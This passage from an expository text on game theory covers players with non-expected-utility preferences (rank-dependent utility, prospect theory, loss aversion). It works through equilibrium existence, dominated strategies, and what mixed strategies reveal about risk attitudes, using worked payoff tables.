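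Column maximizes expected utility. Row uses a functional of the kind Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, which is rank-dependent utility with u(x) = x. Here, Row values a lottery at the average of the worse half of its outcomes, or conditional value-at-risk with α = 0.5. This functional respects dominance only weakly, but Dekel and colleagues chose it just to keep the example simple.

Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Against Left, Row gets 0 with probability p and 2 otherwise. The average of the worse half is 2 − 4p if p is at most one half, and 0 if p is larger. Against Right, Row gets 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so the average of the worse half is 1 if p is at most one half, and 4p − 1 if p is larger. Row then faces the Left average with probability q and the Right average with probability 1 − q, and again takes the average of the worse half. Maximizing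 this final average over p gives Row's best replies.

| Probability of Left (q) | Row's best probability of Up (p) | Value to Row |
|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | 0 | 2q |
| above 1/3, up to 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1/4 | 1 |
| exactly 1/3 | anything from 0 to 1/4, or 1 | 1 |
| below 1/3 | 1 | 3(1 − 2q) |

At p = 1/4, Row's coin hedges against Column's draw. The mixture is worth 1 against both Left and Right, so the draw no longer matters to Row.

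Column gets p on average from Left and 1 − p from Right. Column therefore plays Left if p is above 1/2, plays Right if p is below 1/2, and mixes only if p is exactly 1/2. If Row chooses any p up to 1/4, Column plays Right for certain, and Row then wants to play Up. But if Row plays Up, Column plays Left for certain, and Row then wants to play Down. This cycle stops only if Row chooses p = 1/2, but Row never chooses a value between 1/4 and 1.

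When q = 1/3, Up and Down are each worth 1 to Row. An even mixture of them is worth 1 if Row's coin comes first, 2/3 under reduction, and 1/3 if Row's coin comes second. Row is therefore willing to mix evenly only if Row's coin comes first, and p = 1/2 with q = 1/3 is then an equilibrium. In the other two cases, the game has no equilibrium.

### A game that detects nonlinearity

The usual existence proof doesn't work in this example because Row's best replies have a gap. Dekel and colleagues' second theorem shows that this problem extends to any player who takes the second view and satisfies compound independence. Unless she has expected-utility preferences, there is some game and some opposing strategy for which her best replies do not form a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members).

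The proof uses a game built from any two lotteries X and Z, each with N equally likely payoffs. Both players have 2N actions. In Row's table, the payoffs of X fill the top-left and bottom-right quarters, and those of Z fill the other two. Within each quarter, every row has the same payoffs, shifted one place from the row above. If X is an even chance of 0 or 2, and Z is a sure 1, Row's payoffs are as follows.

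| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **R2** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **R3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **R4** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose Column plays all four actions equally often, and Row again values a lottery at the average of its worse half. Any single row pays 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, which is worth 1/2, and Row can do no better. If Row mixes R1 and R2 evenly, Row gets the lottery X against C1 or C2, which is worth 0, and gets 1 against C3 or C4. Row therefore faces an even chance of 0 and 1, and the worse half of that is worth 0. So the even mixture of R1 and R2 is not a best reply, even though R1 and R2 both are.

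For the general proof, suppose that Row's set of best replies is convex. Shifting a best reply's probabilities cyclically within each half of the rows, or swapping the two halves, only rearranges the certainty equivalents among Column's equally likely actions, so the result is another best reply. The average of all these best replies is the uniform mixture, so by convexity it is also a best reply. Each single row is worth the same as the uniform mixture, because both give Row the reduced half-and-half mixture of X and Z. So every row is a best reply, and by convexity so is every mixture of rows. One of these is the even mixture of the first N rows, which gives Row a compound lottery, an even chance of facing X or Z. Row must therefore find the compound lottery as good as the reduced one.

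Replacing X with a lottery Y that Row likes equally doesn't change the value of the compound lottery, by compound independence. The reduced mixture of Y and Z is therefore as good as the reduced mixture of X and Z. This property, together with continuity, implies expected utility. The player in the example who averages the worse half violates it. She finds X and a sure 0 equally good, but she values an even mixture of X and Z at 1/2 and an even mixture of the sure 0 and Z at 0.

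The theorem is about best replies, and a game can have an equilibrium even if some mixture of best replies is not itself a best reply. Dekel and colleagues did not know whether expected utility is also necessary for an equilibrium to exist in every game on the second view. They showed that, under compound independence, the two views give the same equilibria in every game only if the players have expected-utility preferences. Any other theory has to specify the order in which players think the draws happen.

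### Whether players carry out the result

A player who prefers to randomize may want to abandon her mixed strategy once the draw has selected an action. A mixed strategy is *dynamically consistent* if the player still wants to carry out whichever action the draw selects. Dekel and colleagues compare three models of what she wants after the draw.

Alice, the prospect-theory decision-maker from the first section, values one gamble at 969, a riskier one at 932, and a mixture with a 1/17 chance of the riskier one at about 1,039. In the model that Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proposed, she applies the same functional after the draw as before it. If the draw selects the riskier gamble, she therefore compares 932 with 969 and switches to the other gamble. This causes no difficulty for a player with a strict aversion to mixing, who never plans to mix two different lotteries. For players like Alice, Karni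 and Safra suggested considering only those mixtures that the player would carry out. But the best of these can change abruptly when the opponent's mixture changes slightly, so an equilibrium may not exist. To guarantee one, Dekel and colleagues had to assume betweenness, which Alice's preferences violate.

Mark Machina argued instead that a risk still matters after a player has borne it. In his account, Alice recognizes that switching now amounts to having planned the safer gamble all along. That plan was worth 969 and the mixture 1,039, so she follows the draw. A player always carries out an optimal plan, because any deviation that tempted her later would have made a better plan from the start. But her preferences after the draw then depend on events that can no longer happen. An analyst therefore can't solve a game backward from its last moves, since the value of a late move depends on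 the rest of the tree. Dekel and colleagues construct a game in which players essentially move in turn and see each other's moves. Analysts would normally solve such a game by working backward, but three equilibria survive the standard test of robustness to small mistakes.

The third model combines Segal's compound independence with the first view. It derives Alice's preferences before the draw from her preferences after it. Before the draw, the mixture is a lottery over the certainty equivalents of the two gambles, so it can't be better than the safer gamble, and Alice never plans to mix. Consistency and existence hold without restrictions on how she values simple lotteries, but the model can't represent a player who likes to randomize.

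### Black-box strategies

Phade and Anantharam keep reduction and deal with consistency by using the device mentioned in the previous section, which carries out the draw for the player. They call a mixture delegated in this way a *black-box strategy*. Access to such a device can change a player's best reply. For example, Alice's only best reply is the safer gamble if she has to choose an action herself, but a mixture if she has a device.

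Phade and Anantharam also separate what a player does from what the opponents know about it, which leads to four equilibrium concepts for prospect-theory players.

| What each player chooses | Opponents know the choice | Opponents have only a probabilistic belief about it |
|---|---|---|
| A definite action | Pure Nash equilibrium: may not exist | Mixed-action Nash equilibrium: always exists |
| A mixture that a device carries out | Black-box Nash equilibrium: may not exist | Mixed black-box Nash equilibrium: always exists |

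Mixed black-box equilibrium is in effect Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs. Mixed-action equilibrium is the equilibrium in beliefs about definite actions, whose existence Kerim Keskin proved in 2016. A pure equilibrium satisfies all four definitions, and a black-box equilibrium is also a mixed black-box equilibrium. Nothing else carries over in general, as one of their examples shows. Row has linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = √p, which produces a taste for mixing, and Column is risk-neutral. Rounded to two decimals, the payoffs are:

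| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2.83, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2.41, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Column mixes evenly, Top and Bottom are each worth 2 to Row, and Column is willing to mix if Row is equally likely to play either. Even mixing by both players is therefore a mixed-action equilibrium. But if Row could use a randomizing device, Row would play Bottom with probability 0.71, a mixture worth 2.08, and Column would no longer mix. Row deliberately chooses an even mixture only if Column plays Right with probability 0.40 instead of 0.50. An equilibrium exists under both ways of evaluating Row's randomization, but the predictions for Column differ.

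If Row's payoffs become losses of the same size and the weighting function stays the same, the value of every mixture changes sign and Row becomes averse to mixing. Half-and-half is still an equilibrium in beliefs, because Column can believe that Row will choose one action outright and is equally likely to choose Top or Bottom. But Row would no longer let a randomizing device make the choice.

The distinction matters for every prospect-theory player who isn't an expected-utility maximizer, because Phade and Anantharam prove that prospect-theory preferences satisfy betweenness only if they coincide with expected utility. Some other theories that drop independence, such as Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, do satisfy betweenness. Under these theories, a mix of equally good actions is as good as each action alone, so evaluating the whole lottery and evaluating each action separately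 lead to the same equilibria.

### The argument between the two evaluations

The case for whole-lottery evaluation is that a player who cares about money should care about the distribution of money she ends up with. With action-by-action evaluation, she can value the same odds on the same prizes differently depending on whether she does the randomizing herself. At q = 1/3 in the game with Yaari's functional, Row values an even mixture of Up and Down at 1, but would value a lottery ticket with the same prizes and probabilities at 2/3. Whole-lottery evaluation also allows for people who randomize on purpose, as some do in experiments.

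Whole-lottery evaluation leaves many games without a prediction. Fiat and Papadimitriou (*When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, 2010) adopted it and proved that almost all games have no mixed equilibrium when players are risk-averse in the sense of their model. A game with no pure equilibrium will therefore usually have no equilibrium at all. Sandomirskiy and colleagues require a solution concept to assign at least one solution to every game, and Nash equilibrium between whole-lottery players who are averse to mixing does not meet that requirement.

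One argument for action-by-action evaluation is that a player without a device knows how her coin landed by the time she acts, so the only risk she still faces comes from her opponents. The approach also suits models in which nobody tosses a coin, such as the learning model of Liang and colleagues. They define a player's mixed best replies as all mixtures of her best actions, which makes the set convex for any functional. If the functionals are continuous, an equilibrium then exists in every two-player game in which one player has only two actions. Liang and colleagues note that Eric Mazumdar and colleagues treat risk aversion similarly in their work on learning. Keskin's equilibrium for prospect-theory players also evaluates actions one by one.

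As under expected utility, an indifferent player has no reason to choose the equilibrium mixture, so its probabilities must come from beliefs, a population of players, or a history of play. When a mixture represents one of these, the player does not actually randomize, so it makes little sense to count the player's own mixture as risk. Whole-lottery evaluation better describes a player who gives a machine a set of probabilities and must accept the action it draws.

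## Prospect-theory players and dominated strategies

If prospect-theory players evaluate each action separately, an equilibrium always exists, but they may not choose sensibly in it. At a minimum, they should never prefer a dominated action, meaning one that pays less than another whatever the opponent does. Metzger and Rieger (2018) tested both versions of prospect theory against this requirement in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, published in 2019. Players following the original 1979 version never prefer a dominated action, even though that version is notorious for ranking dominated lotteries too high. Players following the cumulative version can prefer one, but only if they have an unusual value function.

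### Money, values and weights

Metzger and Rieger build a game in three layers. The money game lists what each player earns in each cell. The value game replaces every sum x with v(x, r), its value relative to the player's reference point r. The weighted game then applies a weighting function w to the probabilities of the opponents' actions. A player's own probabilities stay unweighted, so the model uses action-by-action evaluation.

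In the game from the first section, Top pays Row 10 against Left and 0 against Right, and Bottom always pays 5. Let r = 0, v(x, r) = x and w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.5), and suppose Column mixes evenly. In Metzger and Rieger's form of the original theory, each of Column's actions gets its own weight, here w(0.5) = 0.435. Top is therefore worth 10 × 0.435 = 4.35 and Bottom is worth 2 × 5 × 0.435 = 4.35, so Row is indifferent. Under cumulative prospect theory, a sure 5 is worth 5, so Row is indifferent only when Left has probability 0.6185, as before. The two versions therefore predict different mixtures for Column even though w is the same.

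The argument from the previous section also proves that an equilibrium exists here. It still works if the reference point depends on everyone's strategies, provided that the reference point varies continuously with them and players treat its current value as fixed when they consider deviating.

Metzger and Rieger show that someone may have no best plan when her reference point jumps. In their example, a single decision-maker chooses between a sure 1 and a sure 2, taking the smaller sum with probability p. Her reference point is 1 if p is positive and 2 if p is zero. She values a gain of g at √g and a loss of g at −2√g. When p is positive, the smaller sum is neither a gain nor a loss and the larger is a gain of 1, so the plan is worth 1 − p. When p is zero, the larger sum is no longer a gain, and the value drops to 0. (Metzger and Rieger print −2, but their formula gives 0.) She therefore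 wants p to be as small as possible without being zero, and no value of p satisfies this.

The example works only if she anticipates the change in her reference point. Under Metzger and Rieger's definition of equilibrium, she takes her reference point as given. Choosing the 2 is then stable, because with r = 2 the smaller sum would be a loss.

A jump in the reference point can also rule out an equilibrium under that definition. Suppose a fair coin replaces Column in the game with Top and Bottom, and Row's reference point is 10 if Row plays Bottom for certain and 0 otherwise. Row has the same value function and, for simplicity, doesn't weight probabilities. At a reference point of 10, Bottom is a sure loss worth −4.47 and Top is worth −3.16, so Row prefers Top. But if Row plays Top with any positive probability, the reference point is 0. Bottom is then worth 2.24 and Top 1.58, so Row prefers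 Bottom.

### When one action dominates another

Original prospect theory can favor a dominated lottery because it overweights small probabilities. Metzger and Rieger adapt an example from Quiggin that compares a sure 1 with a lottery over many slightly smaller sums. If the lottery pays 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, each with probability 0.1, the weighting function above gives each payoff a weight of 0.219. The lottery is then worth 2.07, more than twice the sure 1 that dominates it.

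The same preference can't arise between two actions in a game. Suppose Column plays ten actions equally often. One of Row's actions pays the ten smaller sums, a different one against each of Column's actions, and another always pays 1. The second action's payoff of 1 is now also counted ten times, each with a weight of 0.219, so the action is worth 2.19. Both actions are evaluated over the same events with the same weights, so an action that pays more in every event has the higher total. Metzger and Rieger prove this for any weighting function and any fixed reference point.

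Under the original theory, players avoid dominated actions, but the value they assign to a sure payment depends on how many actions the opponent uses. Suppose we split Column's Left into two identical actions, each with probability 0.25 and hence a weight of 0.308. Top is then worth 6.16 and Bottom 5.26. Row was indifferent before the split but now strictly prefers Top, even though no payoff has changed and the chance of winning 10 is still one half.

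Metzger and Rieger give the following example for cumulative prospect theory. This version omits a third action that is not part of the comparison. The entries are Row's monetary payoffs, and the reference point is 7.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5 | 5 |
| **B** | 6 | 7 |

Row can prefer a strictly dominated strategy under prospect theory. T pays Row 5 in both columns, while B pays 6 against Left and 7 against Right. Row treats 5 and 6 as losses and 7 as a gain. Metzger and Rieger set v(x, r) = x, so the value of each payoff is the payoff itself. The weighting function w(p) = √p/(√p + √(1 − p))² gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.354. T yields only losses, whose weights add up to one, so it is worth 5. B yields a loss and a gain, which are weighted separately, so it is worth 0.354 × 6 + 0.354 × 7 = 4.60 when Column mixes evenly. Row therefore prefers T, and does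 so whenever the probability of Left is between about 0.19 and 0.92.

This result depends on the assumption that v(x, r) = x. Because B mixes a gain with a loss, its weights add to only 0.707, and the missing 0.293 in effect counts as an outcome with value zero. If v(x, r) = x, that outcome is a payoff of 0, which is worse than any payoff in the table. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, the value function is zero at the reference point, which is 7 here, so the missing weight counts as a payoff of 7. With v(x, r) = x − 7, T is worth −2 and B is worth −0.35, so Row prefers B.

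The correction is general because, when values are measured from the reference point, raising a payoff can only increase the weighted total of gains or reduce that of losses. A player who follows cumulative prospect theory therefore never prefers a dominated action. Rindone and colleagues likewise found that dominant strategies in two-by-two games remain dominant under cumulative prospect theory with any weighting function. Metzger and Rieger require the value function to be continuous, increasing and suitably curved on each side of the reference point, but not to be zero there. Under these weaker conditions, they can rule out a preference for the dominated action only when that action yields nothing but gains, when the dominating action yields nothing but losses, or when the weights sum to nearly one.

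They conclude that the original theory may be mathematically preferable for games. But with the usual value function, cumulative prospect theory passes the same test, and splitting one of the opponent's actions in two doesn't change the values it assigns. A value of zero at the reference point also keeps the existence proof valid when the reference point moves. When the reference point rises past a payoff, that payoff switches from the weight for a gain to the weight for a loss, and the action's total value would jump if the payoff's value weren't zero there.

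### When only a mixture dominates

A mixture can dominate an action that no single action dominates. Metzger and Rieger use these payoffs for Row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 0 |
| **M** | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 |

An even mixture of T and B pays 1.5 on average against either column, so it dominates M in money. But a player with v(x) = √x and a reference point of 0 values the mixture at only 0.87 whether Column plays Left or Right, and values M at 1. If Column mixes evenly, M is this player's best reply. This is ordinary risk aversion, and an expected-utility player with u(x) = √x has the same preferences. With v(x) = x^α, the player rejects M once α exceeds ln 2/ln 3, about 0.63, which is below Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of 0.88.

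Metzger and Rieger prove that under the original theory only the curvature of v can cause such a preference. If a prospect-theory player prefers M to the mixture when Column plays some mixed strategy, then an expected-utility player with the same v prefers M to the mixture against at least one of Column's pure strategies. In two-player games, Column can choose probabilities that produce any desired proportions among the weights, so weighting each event separately doesn't change which of Row's actions are best replies to some strategy of Column's.

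Players who are risk-seeking over losses reject M. If the reference point is 4, every payoff in the table is a loss. If a loss of g is worth −2√g, M is worth −3.46 against either column, and the mixture is worth −3. Metzger and Rieger show that such players reject strategies like M in every game that contains only losses.

Cumulative prospect theory can favor M even when v is linear. If Column mixes evenly, M is worth 1 and the mixture of T and B is worth 1.5·(w(0.5) + w(0.5)). With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, w(p) = p^γ/(p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), and γ = 1/3, the two weights add up to 0.397 and the mixture is worth 0.60. Metzger and Rieger regard preferring M as irrational, since the mixture dominates M in values and not only in money. But the preference is hard to fault, because T and B each give an even chance of 0 or 3, and a cautious person may well take a sure 1 instead.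 In this theory, caution can come from the weights as well as from v. Preferring M does require γ below about 0.47, which is a more severe distortion than Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.61 for gains.

### How risk aversion enlarges the rationalizable set

Other players' choices may depend on whether M is a reasonable choice. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination, where each round deletes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the opponents' remaining actions. Under expected utility, an action is never a best reply exactly when another action or a mixture of actions strictly dominates it. With three or more players, this equivalence requires allowing beliefs in which the opponents' actions are correlated.

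Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, held players' rankings of the payoff matrix's cells fixed and changed only their attitudes to risk. Making players more risk-averse by applying a concave function to their payoffs never removes actions from the rationalizable set, and making them less risk-averse with a convex function never adds any. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, found that risk aversion and aversion to unknown probabilities both expand the set of actions that are best replies to some belief.

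Against any given action by Column, M gives a sure payoff and a mixture of T and B gives a lottery. If Row prefers the lottery, a less risk-averse Row does too. So if the mixture beats M against every action by Column, M remains dominated when Row becomes less risk-averse. Elimination therefore removes at least as many actions as before.

Adding a column and payoffs for Column shows how much this can matter. Row's payoffs come first.

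| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **M** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |

If Row is risk-neutral, the even mixture of T and B dominates M. Once M is eliminated, Column gets nothing from Center and never plays it, so only the four corner cells remain. If Row's utility is √x, M is a best reply to an even mixture of Left and Right, and Center is a best reply to M, so all nine cells survive. An analyst who wrongly assumes risk neutrality would rule out five cells that rational players could reach.

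Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) show in *The comparative statics of dominance* that transforming payoffs is sure to expand the set of undominated actions in every game only if the function applied is increasing and concave, apart from degenerate cases in which some payoffs become constant. The set is sure to contract in every game only if the function is convex and strictly increasing. The function may differ from one profile of opponents' actions to another, but a payoff against one profile must not affect the transformed payoffs against another. A function that is neither concave nor convex, such as the cube of the payoff, guarantees neither effect.

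Prospect theory's S-shaped value function belongs to this last group whenever the reference point lies inside the range of payoffs. In the three-by-two table, let the reference point be 1, with a gain of g worth √g and a loss of g worth −λ√g. M is then worth 0, and the even mixture is worth (√2 − λ)/2 against either column, so M is dominated exactly when λ is below √2, or about 1.41. Prospect theory therefore has no general tendency to enlarge or shrink the rationalizable set. Its effect depends on where the reference point lies and how heavily losses count.

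Weinstein also showed that the rationalizable set is largest under extreme risk aversion and smallest under extreme risk-seeking. In generic two-player games, every Nash equilibrium at either extreme is close to pure. In the game with Top and Bottom, a Row player with utility −exp(−x) is indifferent only if Column plays Left with probability 0.993. Row still plays each action with probability one half, because Column's payoffs take only two values. Generic games exclude such ties, so the result about near-pure equilibria doesn't cover this game.

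### Reference points that players' expectations determine

So far the reference point has come from outside the game. *On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games* argues that it can't be fixed in advance, because it should depend on the player's own strategy, her payoffs and her opponents' strategies. *Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (Shalev 1997, published in 2000) had already made the reference point part of the equilibrium. A payoff x at or above the reference point r is worth x, and a payoff below it is worth x − λ(r − x), where λ measures loss aversion. Shalev doesn't weight probabilities. A reference point is consistent with a lottery if it equals the lottery's average value, calculated using that reference point. Each lottery has exactly one consistent reference point, because the average value never rises as r rises. In a loss-aversion equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply given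 her reference point, and her reference point is consistent with the lottery over payoffs she expects.

In one of Shalev's games, Row has the following payoffs. Column gets 2 if Row plays C. Otherwise, Column gets 1 when Row gets 0 and 0 when Row gets 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without loss aversion, an even mixture of A and B pays Row 0.5 and dominates C. In the only Nash equilibrium, Row mixes A and B evenly and Column mixes Left and Right evenly. If λ = 1 for both players and Column mixes evenly, the reference point consistent with A satisfies r = ½·1 + ½·(0 − r), so A is worth r = 1/3. By symmetry B is also worth 1/3, and so is any mixture of the two. C is worth 0.4, so Row plays C.

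With a reference point of 0.4 and a probability q of Left, A is worth q − 0.4(1 − q). This is below 0.4 when q is below 4/7, and B is worth less than 0.4 when q is above 3/7. Column gets 2 from either action against C. Every q between 3/7 and 4/7 therefore gives an equilibrium in which Row plays C, even though a mixture dominates C in the original payoffs. This fits Weinstein's result, since for any fixed reference point Shalev's value function is an increasing concave function of the payoff.

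Shalev proved that a loss-aversion equilibrium always exists if players take their reference points as given when they consider a deviation. In simultaneous games, the equilibria are the same if players instead expect the reference point to adjust, because a deviation is worth more than r when measured from r if and only if the reference point consistent with that deviation exceeds r. The two assumptions gave different answers in Metzger and Rieger's example with the sure 1 and the sure 2 because the reference point there didn't have to be consistent. Players with Shalev's consistent reference points evaluate lotteries in the same way as in Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, so here too it doesn't matter whether they count their own randomization as risk.

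A player can benefit from being more loss averse. In a three-player game from Shalev, player 3 chooses between a sure payoff of 0.45 and a bet on player 2's action, and the sure option also doubles player 1's payoffs. When player 1's loss aversion λ rises from 1 to 2, player 2 has to change the mixture slightly to keep player 1 indifferent. The bet's value to player 3 then falls from 0.457 to 0.443, so player 3 switches to the sure option, which raises player 1's equilibrium value from 0.457 to 0.693.

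Kerim Keskin combined a reference point of this kind with all of cumulative prospect theory, including probability weighting, in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* (2016). According to Metzger and Rieger, his reference point is roughly the value a player gets from the strategies being played. Each combination of strategies determines it uniquely, and Keskin used this to prove that an equilibrium exists. He also defined a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player wants to disobey. Under expected utility, the set of correlated equilibria is always convex. *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* shows that this set can be disconnected when players have cumulative prospect theory preferences.

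Other authors let expectations determine the reference point in different ways. *On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games* compares Shalev's equilibrium with two alternatives. In one, the reference point depends on which actions players use with positive probability, but not on how often they use them, so it can jump when the probability of an action reaches zero, as in Metzger and Rieger's example. *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction* (Dato, Grunewald and Müller, 2015) extends Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory to games. In that theory, a player compares each payoff with the whole distribution of payoffs she expected instead of with a single number.

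## What a mixture reveals, and about whom

Up to now the preferences came first and the play followed from them. An observer usually sees only the play and wants to infer the preferences. Consider a general two-by-two game, with Row's payoffs first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a, e | b, f |
| **Bottom** | c, g | d, h |

Suppose Row prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right (a > c and d > b), while Column prefers Right against Top and Left against Bottom (f > e and g > h). The game then has no pure equilibrium. Let q be the probability of Left, p the probability of Top, and ρ(x, y; q) the value Row gives to a lottery that pays x with probability q and y otherwise. Row evaluates each action separately.

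As in the earlier examples, Row has to be indifferent between Top and Bottom, since otherwise both players would settle on definite actions:

ρ(a, b; q) = ρ(c, d; q).

The payoffs and functional in this condition are Row's, but the condition determines q, how often Column plays Left. An observer therefore has to infer Row's attitude to risk from Column's play. A matching condition with Column's payoffs and functional determines p.

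A continuous functional gives Top and Bottom equal value at some q, because Top is worth less than Bottom at q = 0 and more at q = 1. If a > b and d ≥ c, there is only one such q, since raising q makes Top better and Bottom no better. If both actions pay more against Left than against Right, some nonlinear functionals give them equal value at several values of q.

In the game from the first section, Top pays Row 10 against Left and 0 against Right, and Bottom always pays 5. The functionals introduced there, with the same parameter values, give these equilibrium mixtures for Column:

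| Row's functional | Probability of Left |
|---|---|
| Average payoff | 0.500 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 0.600 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 0.619 |
| K_a with a = −0.1 | 0.622 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.688 |
| Expected utility with u(x) = √x | 0.707 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.707 |

Row plays Top half of the time in every case, whatever Column's risk attitude, because Column's payoffs take only two values. If Column had three or more different payoffs, making Column more cautious could change how often Row plays Top, but it would not change q.

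The last two functionals give the same mixture because both value a chance q of winning 10 the same as a sure 10q². This match depends on the size of the prize. If we double all of Row's payoffs, the √x player still needs Left with probability 0.707, but the mean-minus-variance player needs 0.809, because doubling a lottery's payoffs quadruples its variance.

### Utility or probability weighting

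Changing the stakes does not always help. Suppose Row gets 4 or 0 from Top and 0 or 1 from Bottom, and Column gets 1 whenever Row gets 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A risk-neutral Row is indifferent at q = 1/5. An expected-utility Row with u(x) = √x is indifferent when 2q = 1 − q, so q = 1/3. A rank-dependent Row with linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = p² is indifferent when 4q² = (1 − q)². Taking square roots gives 2q = 1 − q, so q is again 1/3. Column's mixture is the same in the last two cases, although Row's caution comes entirely from the curvature of utility in one and entirely from the weighting of probabilities in the other.

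Changing the numbers in the table would not distinguish these two players as long as each action pays either zero or one positive amount. The √x player values a chance q of winning x at q√x, which is as good as receiving q²x for certain. The other player values it at q²x directly. Both therefore rank all such lotteries identically and make the same choices in any game with these payoffs, regardless of the number of actions.

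The same problem arises with other functions. If u(0) = 0, a rank-dependent player values a chance q of winning x at w(q)u(x). Raising both w and u to the same positive power raises this product to that power, which leaves the player's ranking of such gambles unchanged. For u(x) = x^α and w(p) = p^β, data from such games can reveal only the ratio α/β, which is 1/2 for both of our players.

To separate them, we need a lottery whose lower payoff is not zero.

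| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 1 | 4, 0 |

The √x player is indifferent when 3q + (1 − q) = 2, which gives q = 1/2. The player with linear utility gets at least 1 from Top and a further 8 with decision weight q², so this player is indifferent when 1 + 8q² = 4, which gives q of about 0.61. Adding 1 to both payoffs of a lottery raises the linear-utility player's certainty equivalent by exactly 1. It raises the √x player's by more, because √x is less curved at higher payoffs.

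With the ratio α/β held at 1/2, the predicted q in this game rises with α, from 0.32 at α = 1/4 to 0.50 at α = 1/2 and 0.61 at α = 1. So if the observer is confident that Row's functional belongs to this family, the first game identifies the ratio and the second identifies the two exponents. Without that restriction, a great many functionals fit a single observed frequency. For example, a Row with linear utility and w(1/2) = 3/8 also needs Left half of the time in the second game. Distinguishing the exponents also takes a lot of data. Over 100 independent plays, an observed frequency has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the predictions for α = 1/2 and α = 1 are only 11 points apart.

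Some philosophers think the distinction matters a good deal. Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about a gamble's overall shape, such as its minimum or its spread, as well as its individual outcomes. As *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* explains, her risk-weighted expected utility represents this attitude with a third parameter, alongside the usual utilities and probabilities. On her view, someone for whom extra money matters less and less differs from someone who dislikes spread, even if they make the same choices in every game where the payoff is either a prize or zero.

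### Games with two outcomes

If Row can only win or lose, the mixture contains no information about risk attitudes. An action that wins more often dominates one that wins less often, so every monotone functional ranks it higher. Row is therefore indifferent only when both actions win equally often, and the q that achieves this does not depend on Row's risk attitude. This q is also the same under whole-lottery evaluation, as in Crawford's game with r = 1.

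Such games are therefore useful for testing equilibrium itself, because an experimenter cannot attribute a deviation to risk aversion. Subjects usually play many rounds, so their total winnings can take many values. In *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, Wooders and Shachat (2001) showed that risk attitudes still don't matter when two players with strictly opposed interests play a finite sequence of two-outcome games. In any Nash equilibrium of the whole sequence, play at each stage is an equilibrium of that stage's game, provided that preferences over certain overall results satisfy a monotonicity condition. With more than two players, they obtained an invariance result for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which play must also be an equilibrium from every later point onward.

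The size of the prize is irrelevant too, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath found counterintuitive in their textbook *Games of Strategy* (1999). The puzzle is easiest to see in American football. Suppose the offense needs one yard and can run, which is fairly safe, or pass, which works well only if the defense isn't expecting it. The offense's chances of success, in made-up numbers, are:

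| | Defense guards against the run | Defense guards against the pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Pass** | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The two plays succeed equally often when the defense guards against the run with probability 4/7. The defense is indifferent when the offense runs with probability 6/7. Neither probability depends on whether the play decides a championship or a practice match.

*Third down with a yard to go* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2001) showed that the invariance comes from the reduction axiom, not the independence axiom. Under reduction, only the overall chance of winning matters, so any monotone functional, linear or not, gives the same answer. Without reduction, a player can treat uncertainty about the opponent differently from uncertainty about whether the play will work.

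Grant and colleagues used recursive expected utility, which applies expected utility at each stage separately. Suppose winning is worth W and losing is worth 0. The offense calculates the expected value of each cell, such as 0.6W, applies a function φ to each value, and averages the results over the defense's choices. If the defense guards against the run with probability q, running is worth qφ(0.6W) + (1 − q)φ(0.7W), and passing is worth qφ(0.9W) + (1 − q)φ(0.3W). A linear φ restores reduction and the answer of 4/7. With φ(y) = 1 − exp(−y), the offense dislikes uncertainty about the defense, and q is 0.63 when W = 1 and 0.83 when W = 5. As the prize grows, passing becomes less attractive, so the defense needs to guard against it less often to keep the offense indifferent.

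Here, too, each side's mixture reflects the other side's preferences. If the defense has the same φ and the same stakes, the offense runs with probability 0.853 when W = 1 and 0.868 when W = 5. Giving up reduction doesn't guarantee that W affects the mixtures, since a power function φ(y) = y^k multiplies every cell by the same factor W^k and leaves both mixtures unchanged. To guarantee the effect that football fans expect, Grant and colleagues needed conditions on φ analogous to those economists use to predict how risk-taking responds to a change in circumstances.

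The football example depends on the outcome being random even after both players' actions are fixed. If each pair of actions determined the outcome with certainty, each action's lottery would have only one stage, and a player who evaluates actions separately would have no compound lottery to reduce.

### When caution pays

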